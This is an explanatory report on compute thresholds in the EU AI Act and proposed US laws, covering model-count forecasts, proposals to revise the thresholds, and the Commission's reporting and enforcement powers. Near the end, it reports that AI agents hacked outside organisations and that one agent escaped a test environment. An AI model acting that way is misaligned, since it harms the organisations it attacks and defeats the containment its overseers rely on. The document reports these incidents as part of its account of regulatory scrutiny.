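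The forecast begins with the largest training run of each year. Its compute depends on how much the developer spends on hardware, how much computation a dollar of hardware buys, and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI started from a cluster costing about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. It put the price of an H100 at $24,000 to $48,000, including a share of the servers and networking. At the midpoint of $36,000, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If each performs 5e14 useful operations per second for 100 days, the total is

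83,000 chips × 5e14 × 8.64e6 seconds = 3.6e26 FLOP

which is close to Epoch AI's current estimate for Grok-3. In the median scenario, spending then triples every year, each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before, and runs get about 13% longer. Epoch AI puts the combined growth of the largest run at 4.6 times a year.

Epoch AI next estimated how much compute all the other models use. It took the notable models from 2010 to 2024 and expressed each one's training compute as a fraction of the largest run's. In most years, a few models were near the top and many were far below it. Epoch AI adjusted the upper end of this distribution so that a chosen number of models had more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Then it projected how many notable models would come out in the year, drew that many values at random from the distribution, and counted the ones above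 the threshold.

The count accelerates because the threshold is fixed while the compute used to train models rises. A model needs a tenth of the largest run's compute to exceed 1e26 FLOP when that run is 1e27 FLOP, but only a hundredth when it is 1e28, which far more developers can manage. Epoch AI expected 1e26 FLOP, the frontier of training compute in 2025, to be average for a notable model in 2030.

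Epoch AI varied three of the inputs to produce a conservative and an aggressive scenario alongside the median one.

| Value in 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in the year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
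| Total above 10^26 FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario mostly continues past trends. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building, then stop increasing their spending because AI progress disappoints them. The aggressive scenario assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. Epoch AI first used $300 billion for the median cluster and $2 trillion for the aggressive one, but lowered both after calculating how much electricity all the projected training would need.

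The forecast depends more on the shape of the historical distribution than these scenarios might suggest. That shape has varied a lot between years, and Epoch AI found that basing the forecast on 2010 or on 2017 alone could change the predicted count by up to a factor of two. For the first few years, the count also depends heavily on how many developers stay close to the largest run. Hardware efficiency and the length of runs hardly matter by comparison.

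Epoch AI tested the approach by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting how many new models would appear in 2024 above each of four high thresholds. The predictions were off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. These are decent results, considering that the 2019 data predates GPT-3. But the test extended the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from spending, so it doesn't cover the approach's first step. Epoch AI also compared the predictions with the models it had recorded, so a forecast can do well on the test and still miss models whose compute nobody outside the company knows.

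That limitation affects the forecast's assumptions too. Epoch AI based its projected number of models on those with a compute estimate. Their number had grown by 18% a year since 2010, while the number of all notable base models had grown by 12% a year. In 2023, Epoch AI had estimates for 44 out of 70 models, or 63%. Continuing both trends gives 61 out of 88 in 2025 and 140 out of 155, or 90%, in 2030. The median scenario projects 162 models with an estimate in 2030, which is more than the 155 notable models the 12% trend gives in total. Epoch AI considered the difference between the two trends small compared with the spread between its scenarios. That is true for the total number of models, but the forecast also assumes that outsiders will know the training compute of a growing share of notable models, and among the leading closed models that share has fallen.

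### How Kumar and Manning forecast the count

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute used to train all models in a year, rather than from the largest training run. They divide that total among models of different sizes as developers have in the past, which gives the number of models in each size range.

Suppose all training in some year takes 1e28 FLOP and 10% of it goes to models between 1e25 and 1e26. If a typical model in that range takes 3e25 FLOP, the range's 1e27 FLOP is enough for about 33 models. Repeating the calculation for each higher range gives the rest of the year's new models above 1e25. An error in how the compute is divided matters as much as an error in the total. If 20% went to the 1e25 to 1e26 range instead, it would contain about 67 models.

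Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. The table compares their medians with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's figures are for the start of the year, so its figure for the start of 2027 corresponds to theirs for the end of 2026.

| Date | Epoch AI, above 10^26 | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 |
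|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 10 | | |
| End of 2026 | About 30 (conservative 10, aggressive 80) | 24 (12 to 38) | 77 (51 to 119) |
| Start of 2028 | 80 | | |
| End of 2028 | | 81 (45 to 148) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Start of 2030 | 235 (conservative 61, aggressive 528) | | |

The two forecasts agree well for the end of 2026 and then diverge. Epoch AI's median reaches 80 models above 10^26 about a year before Kumar and Manning's does, even though Epoch AI counts only notable models. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the total above 10^25 grows by about 46% a year between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, and the total above 10^26 by about 84%. The number would grow much more slowly if the threshold moved with the largest training run.

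### The forecasts against late 2026

Epoch AI has at some point estimated that at least four models were above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. That count is far below both median forecasts for the end of 2026, and it is also below Epoch AI's conservative scenario and the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval.

The largest known training run is also smaller than projected. If the largest run had grown by 4.6 times a year since Grok 3 came out in February 2025, it would now be between 5e27 and 7e27 FLOP. Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP, is at most a tenth of that. Epoch AI's median scenario had models above 1e27 FLOP appearing about a year after the first ones above 1e26, in early 2026, but no public estimate is that high.

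Spending, however, has kept up with the forecast. In September 2026, Epoch AI described an Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, with capital costs of about $35 billion, as the largest known AI data centre. A $3 billion cluster whose cost tripled every year would reach $27 billion at the start of 2027. The comparison is rough, because the forecast counts only computing hardware and a training run may not use a whole data centre. But the conservative scenario, in which the largest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, already looks too low.

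The New Carlisle site has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the site can perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days and 10^27 in about six weeks. The hardware for much larger training runs therefore exists. Companies have either used it for other things or carried out large runs that outsiders can't identify.

### The turn away from ever larger pre-training runs

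Through most of 2025, companies limited the size of their training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. The largest runs weren't producing the best models. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which had been a disappointment. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he thought OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

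Companies were also short of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. OpenAI needed the same chips to serve its users and run experiments. Making each model a hundred times larger than the one two years before would require computing capacity to grow tenfold every year, which he called unrealistic. With three years between models, capacity would have to grow about fivefold a year, which he thought might be feasible.

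Reinforcement learning offered a cheaper way to improve models, as it did for GPT-5, so developers could stop scaling up pre-training for a while. Earlier, demand for AI products after GPT-4's release had pushed developers towards models that cost less to run. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models that followed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had close to ten times fewer parameters. A smaller model doesn't necessarily use less training compute, since developers can train it on more data, and Epoch AI's 2025 list puts GPT-4o above GPT-4 in training compute.

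None of this was likely to last. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that post-training compute could not keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year, because it would soon make up a large part of the compute budget. After that, total compute would grow almost as fast as post-training compute. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Epoch's Josh You expected pre-training to reach the next step, 10^27 FLOP, only in 2027. Some suggested that xAI had already reached that level, but Transformer considered the claim dubious, and other estimates were closer to 10^26 FLOP.

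The chip shortage has since eased. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. A run on 200,000 H100s would have used about half of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024 and 12% a year later. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

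More chips don't necessarily lead to larger final training runs, though. Epoch AI compared three companies' spending on research and development compute and found that final training runs made up about 10% of it at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. A company could triple its computing capacity and put nearly all the increase into these other uses.

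This slowdown can explain why so few models were above 10^26 FLOP in 2025, but not why the count above 10^25 stopped at 33. A model trained with one to three times GPT-4's compute is above the EU's 10^25 threshold but below California's 10^26 threshold, so developers who stayed in that range still added to the EU count with every new base model.

### How missing estimates lower the count

A public count includes only models for which someone has an estimate or a good enough reason to list them without one. It is roughly the true number multiplied by the share outsiders can assess. If the true number doubles from 40 to 80 while that share falls from 80% to 40%, the public count stays at 32, and from outside it would look as if companies had stopped building large models.

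The share has fallen most among the leading closed models, which are the most likely to be above a threshold and the least likely to come with any details. Imputing compute from benchmark scores can't supply the missing figures for reasoning models. If a company says less about its training runs, the public count falls even if the runs themselves haven't changed.

Delays also leave models out of the count. Epoch AI can take months to add lesser-known models, and evidence about training often comes out long after a release. These gaps are temporary in a database that staff keep updating, but a list that nobody has extended since mid-2025 is missing every later model, including those with a good estimate.

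Applying Epoch AI's 2025 standards to later models gives a rough minimum for the current total. Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max have estimated training compute above 10^25 FLOP. Six other models set records on Epoch AI's capability index between November 2025 and June 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI listed Gemini 2.0 Pro because it performed well and its developer had plenty of chips, and the same is true of these six. If GPT-5 and its successors all share a base model with GPT-4o, they add nothing to the count, and the total is 37. If each had its own training run, the total is 42.

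This minimum leaves out models that were good but never the best, and those should account for most of the growth. As the price of computation falls, more companies can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, but few of them will lead an index. If the pace of 2024 and early 2025 continued for another eighteen months, the total would reach between 58 and 76. Kumar and Manning's median of 77 is just above that range. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the following months. Although nobody could name every model, a total of 60 to 80 is therefore more plausible than 33.

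For 10^26 FLOP the range is much wider. Four models have been estimated above that threshold, while the two median forecasts are 24 and about 30. Most of the difference depends on what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have done since late 2025, the period with the fewest estimates. If they used smaller base models and moderate post-training, the true number could still be below ten. But a run of this size has become cheap for them, and post-training was already growing fast enough to take a model like GPT-5 over the threshold without a larger base model. A number in the teens or twenties would not be surprising.

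The undercount at 10^25 FLOP is likely to get worse as the largest training runs grow further beyond that threshold. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. Epoch's cost test for notability also gets stricter as the largest runs get more expensive. A model passes if training it cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Grok 4 cost around $500 million, so the minimum is about $5 million, and a 10^25 FLOP run still qualifies at roughly $14 million. Once a single training run costs more than about $1.4 billion, a model just above the EU's 10^25 threshold will no longer count as notable on cost alone.

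Stock market filings may provide more information. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic may follow. Epoch AI called such filings its best source so far. These filings give a company's spending over a period, but an outsider would still need to know how the company divided that spending among its training runs to work out the compute used for a particular model.

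## Proposals to raise, index or replace the thresholds

The EU AI Act defines "high impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, but its 10^25 FLOP threshold is fixed. When EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, only a handful of models exceeded it. Cheaper computing has since pushed a growing number of models over it, including many that are far from the best. Better training methods have also made smaller models more capable, so the threshold misses some that would have been exceptional when lawmakers chose it. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate of a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency, a model trained with 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2024 could match one trained with 10^25 FLOP in early 2023.

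### The Commission's power to move the EU line

Article 51(3) of the Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can use the same power to add benchmarks and other indicators. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but can't rewrite it, so changing the threshold is much easier than passing a new law. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change, but doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

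The Commission does not appear to have used the power. Its website still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late November 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

More than a year earlier, in a paper dated 20 January 2025, the French government had asked for the threshold, criteria and indicators to be updated before the duties began to apply that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The French company Mistral AI is the only European developer on Epoch AI's list of 33 models, and its Mistral Large, at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,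 would be well below a threshold of 10^26.

Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, also supported revising the threshold and a way to rebut the presumption. The Act already allows rebuttal in exceptional cases, so they presumably wanted an easier or better-defined route. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of digital law.

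Germany then proposed using the Digital Omnibus to revise the criteria for systemic risk so that they looked beyond computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. In *AI Act Simplification* (2025), the German digital industry association Bitkom called for regular reviews of the threshold and, in the long term, an approach based on capabilities. When the Commission published its Omnibus proposal without a higher threshold, the lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained of a missed opportunity, Euronews (2025) reported.

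In the United States, the state laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the current dispute is over a lower one. Anthropic has drafted a federal safety bill that would reportedly treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. That figure comes from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, whose criticism of the bill is reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks argues that such a threshold would eventually cover start-ups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Nobody outside the companies can check that comparison, because the largest public estimate for any model is 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4.

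### A higher fixed line

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes the most detailed case for a 10^26 threshold in Europe. It argues that 10^25 covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Jaime Sevilla, one of its four authors, co-founded Epoch AI.

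Much of their argument is that a regulator required to examine every model above the threshold can't do so thoroughly if there are too many. Their forecast of the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 60 to 80 models are now above 10^25, there are about two per staff member.

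Raising the threshold tenfold would have only a short-lived effect. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, so it increases tenfold in about a year and a half. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest the effect would last slightly longer, about two years, because they expect about as many models above 10^26 at the end of 2028 as above 10^25 at the end of 2026.

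For this reason Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, though elsewhere in the study they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Even with reviews every six months, each review would have to allow for training compute doubling before the next. Since a training run takes two to six months, they also want regulators to publish projected ranges, so that a developer doesn't start a run under one rule and finish it under another.

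An outsider could apply a higher fixed threshold as easily as the current one, but would have less evidence to work with. Developers such as Meta and Huawei have published enough inputs to place some models around 10^25 with confidence. No developer has published such inputs for any of the four models that Epoch AI has at some point put above 10^26. A higher threshold would shorten the EU's list and, for now, make it more dependent on what closed developers tell the regulator.

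### A line that moves with the largest run

Lawmakers could define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, rather than choose a new number every year or two. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a year would come within a factor of ten of that run. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 models in every year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

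The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest stays steady because it depends on how developers divide the year's training compute, not on the total. In 2023, these models took about 90% of the compute that Kumar and Manning could account for. Suppose this share holds, and a typical model in the group takes a fifth as much compute as the largest. If the largest run takes 25% of the year's total, the other models share 65% and take about 5% each, so there are 13 of them, or 14 with the largest. The result changes greatly if the largest run takes a different share.

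| Largest run's share of the year's training compute | Models within a factor of ten of it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 41 |
| 25% | 14 |
| 50% | 5 |

In Kumar and Manning's data, GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the total for 2020, and Google's Minerva accounted for 15% of the total for 2022. A relative threshold therefore avoids runaway growth in the number of models covered, but it doesn't guarantee a regulator a fixed workload, because that number rises if more companies can afford to train near the frontier.

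The greater difficulty for outsiders is knowing where the threshold is. If Grok 4 is the largest run, a threshold at a tenth of its compute would be 5e25 FLOP, slightly below GPT-5's estimated 6.6e25. But Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 estimate Speculative, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 1.6e24 to 1.6e27 FLOP. If an unannounced run has reached 1e27 FLOP, the threshold is at least 1e26 and GPT-5 is probably below it.

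This uncertainty adds to the uncertainty about each model's compute. A model with a Likely estimate of 2e26 FLOP has an 84% chance of being above a fixed line at 5e25. If the line is instead a tenth of Grok 4's true compute, and the two errors are independent, the chance falls to 71%.

A regulator that received the figures confidentially could calculate the threshold exactly, but publishing a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would reveal that run's size. Erben and colleagues also argue that developers couldn't plan around a threshold that might jump with a competitor's next model, and that leading companies could time their disclosures to influence it. For example, a company might announce a very large run to raise the threshold above its own smaller models.

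They also suggest tying the threshold to the general growth trend of frontier models, which would be more robust than relying on a single run and would let everyone know the threshold in advance. But the trend can fail too. If the largest run had kept growing at Epoch AI's projected 4.6 times a year since Grok-3, a tenth of it would now be 5e26 to 7e26, and no model with a public estimate would be clearly above the threshold.

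### Testing capabilities

A threshold based on test results would measure more directly what the Act is concerned with. Outsiders could also check much of it, because anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark on it, even if the developer has disclosed nothing about its training. Reasoning models are no harder to rank by test results than other models, although their scores are a poor guide to their training compute.

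It is hard to choose a test that holds up as a legal standard. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, calls capability evaluations the best measure but concedes that benchmarks don't yet offer legal certainty. Models reach the top scores, new benchmarks replace the old ones, and there is no standard way to run them. A public test also measures only what a company has put on sale, and the score depends on the tools and time the tester allows.

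The submission therefore proposes a threshold of 10^26, with a capability test as an optional alternative to compute. That would make an outside count harder than either test alone, because outsiders couldn't tell which test a provider had used. A broader right to rebut the presumption would have the same effect unless the Commission published its decisions. The submission also proposes no longer counting compute used for synthetic data, on the grounds that companies can't isolate the part that ends up in the final training set. This would help outsiders, since their estimates usually leave that compute out.

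Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, lies somewhere between compute and capability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models showing that it improves with training compute. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed perplexity in November 2026 as a measure for agreed limits on AI. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

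### Counting users

The Act also accounts for risk that comes from wide use. When the Commission considers designating a model, it must presume a high impact on the EU market if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. It must also consider the number of registered end users.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out how a regulator could measure reach, which they define as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They worry mainly about bias, because a slight political slant matters little in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions. A model with such a slant needn't be especially capable, so a compute threshold could miss it. They expect this kind of harm to be less severe than a catastrophe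 caused by a frontier model, but think it is almost certainly happening already.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that user numbers are harder to observe than training compute. They considered downloads, social media mentions, search traffic, citations and news coverage, and rejected all of them because none shows how many people in the EU used a particular model in a particular month. Surveys are difficult too, because people know that they use ChatGPT but often not which model answers them, and the regulator would have to repeat the survey regularly to notice when a model crossed the threshold.

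Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that any company serving more than a set number of users, however small the company, report monthly users for each model. The regulator would add up the figures from every company offering the same model. The reports would have to cover APIs as well as apps, because a single business customer connected to a model may run an app with a million users. An outsider could still be confident that the main model behind a very popular chatbot was above any plausible threshold, but could not produce a reliable list of the other models above it.

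### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

The best-known defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), accepts that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. It proposes that regulators use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models to look at and which companies must study their models' risks. Closer evaluation would then determine what a company has to do about those risks.

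For that limited job, they argue, no other measure has all of compute's advantages. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts. Cutting compute to avoid the rules generally makes the model weaker. Compute also rises with cost, so a compute threshold spares small companies. Capability tests and risk estimates track danger better but need a trained model, and user numbers are available only after release. The industry submission also prefers compute for now, over the amount of data, whose quality is hard to measure, and over the amount of money invested.

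If the reported threshold is right, Anthropic's draft bill would similarly use compute to determine which models are examined, but not which releases are blocked. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators would examine frontier models, and the government could ask a judge to stop a release only over a risk of at least $1 billion in damage or dozens of deaths or serious injuries.

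The computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned in 2024 whether training compute tracks risk well enough to regulate by, and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the difference between a filter and a final judgement. Their reply is good for harmless models that the filter stops, since this wastes time but further checks can release them. It is weaker for dangerous models that the filter lets through, because nobody checks those further.

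Developments since then have favoured Hooker on that point. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's reinforcement learning took 10% to 200% as much compute as its pre-training. By then Heim, who co-wrote the 2025 study with Erben, had joined in recommending a definition that includes post-training by default.

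According to that study, compute thresholds would become useless if companies kept the same base model and made it much more capable with post-training that used little compute. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on GPT-4o, OpenAI was already reusing a base model, although the post-training took a lot of compute. The compute used to answer questions further weakens the link between training compute and capability.

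Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy because it would also bring in hundreds of old models. Erben and colleagues would rather have the Commission use its power to designate capable models that fall below the threshold. That depends on someone noticing those models, which is fairly easy when a model is on sale and has public test scores, but impossible when a company keeps the model to itself.

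## What developers must report and what regulators can demand

The EU relies on providers to report their own models. A provider must estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run starts and notify the European Commission within two weeks if the total will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can investigate a provider that doesn't report a model, but it must first learn that the model exists and is probably over the threshold.

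### The provider's own estimate

The Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces in full, let providers use any method of estimation. In the provider's best judgement, the result must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and how uncertain they are.

The guidelines describe the same two methods that Epoch AI uses, one based on chip time and the other on counting operations. The provider has the advantage of knowing the inputs, including chip utilisation, which it can measure but an outsider has to guess. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model took 370,000 hours on H100 chips at an assumed 50% utilisation, which comes to about 6.5e23 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, the same hours would give about 4e23 FLOP.

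Providers can still make mistakes. For example, the total should exclude the work of recalculating intermediate results to save memory, which can add about two operations to the usual six per parameter per token. A provider whose utilisation figure includes that work would report a total a third too high. The guidelines measure error against the reported figure, so this would be an error of 25%, which is most of the allowance.

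The 30% allowance matters only near the 1e25 FLOP threshold. If a provider reports 7.7e24 FLOP, the true total could be as high as 1.0e25, and if it reports 1.4e25, the true total could be as low as 1.0e25. Even if a provider honestly reports a figure between these two, the model could be on either side of the threshold. For an outside estimate with Epoch AI's best confidence label, this uncertain range is wider, from 3.3e24 to 3e25.

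Before training, the compute used after pre-training is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose a company plans a pre-training run of 8e24 FLOP. If reinforcement learning adds 10%, the total is 8.8e24 and the company does not have to notify. If it adds 50%, the total is 1.2e25, which is above the threshold. The guidelines call for early notification when the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold, so whether notification is due may depend on plans that the company has not settled yet.

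### Notifying the Commission

The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when the provider learns that it will. A company that decides in January to start a 2e25 FLOP run in March should notify the European Commission in January, long before an outside tracker could see the finished model. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3e25 FLOP, and explain how the provider estimated it. Providers submit it through EU SEND, a secure platform described on the Commission's page for providers.

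Until the Commission adopts other indicators, only two things trigger a notification under the guidelines: reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or modifying a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original's training compute. A company that matched the best models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate its model.

The European Commission's FAQ asks providers to notify it of systemic-risk models that they are going to place on the EU market, so a laboratory that trains a very large model without deciding whether to release it could argue that it has nothing to notify yet.

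The obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the guidelines, providers that had trained, were training or were planning a systemic-risk model for release after that date had two weeks to notify the Commission. Models already on the market have a later deadline of August 2027, which covers their whole lifecycle. Nearly all of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came out before August 2025, so their providers seem to have had no need to notify the Commission yet. The Commission's files may therefore include few of the models on Epoch's list, which is the best-known public count.

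### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

A provider can dispute the classification when it notifies the Commission. The most natural argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced despite its compute. The provider has to support this with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The guidelines also strongly advise it to disclose other details, including the number of parameters, the number of training examples and the training techniques. A company that wants an exemption therefore has a reason to give the Commission much of what outsiders would need to estimate the model's compute.

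When a developer argues that its model should fall outside the stricter rules, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. This argument should become easier to make for models near 10^25 FLOP as the leading models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been close to the frontier in 2023 but probably isn't in late 2026. The Commission won't exempt a model with dangerous capabilities because its developer has added safeguards, since the stricter rules themselves require developers to reduce the danger.

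Providers have little to gain from a long dispute, because the stricter duties apply while the Commission considers their arguments, and the European Commission's official text of Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave proves incomplete or misleading.

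If the Commission accepts a developer's argument for exemption, the model is free of the systemic-risk duties even though it is above 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish these decisions, so an outsider could unknowingly keep counting an exempt model as regulated.

### If no notification arrives

The Commission can designate a model even if the provider hasn't notified it. If the model is below the compute threshold and the Commission designates it for its capabilities or impact, the provider's duties start when it hears of the decision. If the model is above the threshold and the provider should have notified the Commission, the duties date back to when the model crossed the threshold, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify.

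The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, helps identify such models. Under Article 90, reproduced in *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, and the European Commission can then use its investigative powers to check whether the suspicion is right. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission announced the start of enforcement in July 2026.

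Insiders are another possible source. The AI Office has opened a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. An engineer who has seen the training logs could tell the office how much compute a model used, which outside experts can only estimate.

### Information requests, evaluations and fines

Article 91 gives the Commission the most direct way to learn a model's training compute. The Commission can demand the documentation that a provider must keep, which includes the computational resources used in training, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, and the Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send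 a request.

The provider has to answer within the period that the Commission sets. Blue Note Logic's *Power to request documentation and information*, a guide to the Act's obligations, lists fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Refusing to answer is a separate offence, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a procedure in which the Commission sends a new request if the first goes unanswered, and a company that ignores the new request risks a fine.

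If the answers aren't good enough, or if the panel has issued an alert, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API (a software connection) or other technical means, including the source code. Tests through an API would show what a model can do but reveal little about how many operations its training took. To find that number, the Office would do better to request training logs and records of chip use under Article 91.

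The Commission can then require a provider to reduce a risk, or restrict or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million on companies with a turnover below €500 million, and up to 3% of turnover on larger ones. Under the guidelines, the Commission can be more lenient with providers that have carried out commitments under the EU's voluntary code of practice, and providers that don't follow the code should expect more requests for information because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

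### Enforcement since August 2026

Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked more than 30 firms about copyright. These firms hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered earlier informal questions.

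The Commission sent questions about safety to developers of the most advanced models, but skipped some because it was already in close contact with them. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. She didn't name the recipients.

None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute, but the AI Office seems to expect providers to have calculated it. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, interprets the requests as a sign that the Office thinks companies have had enough time to check whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

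Later requests have dealt with particular incidents. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the two companies had voluntarily supplied documents, which the Office found insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission had gone back to both companies by late November to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

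Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported a dispute over whether the Act covers such incidents. The OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment, so the Act's exclusion for models still in research or development might apply.

The AI Office has few people for this work. The figure for its evaluation unit is 36 staff, and Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the Office. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

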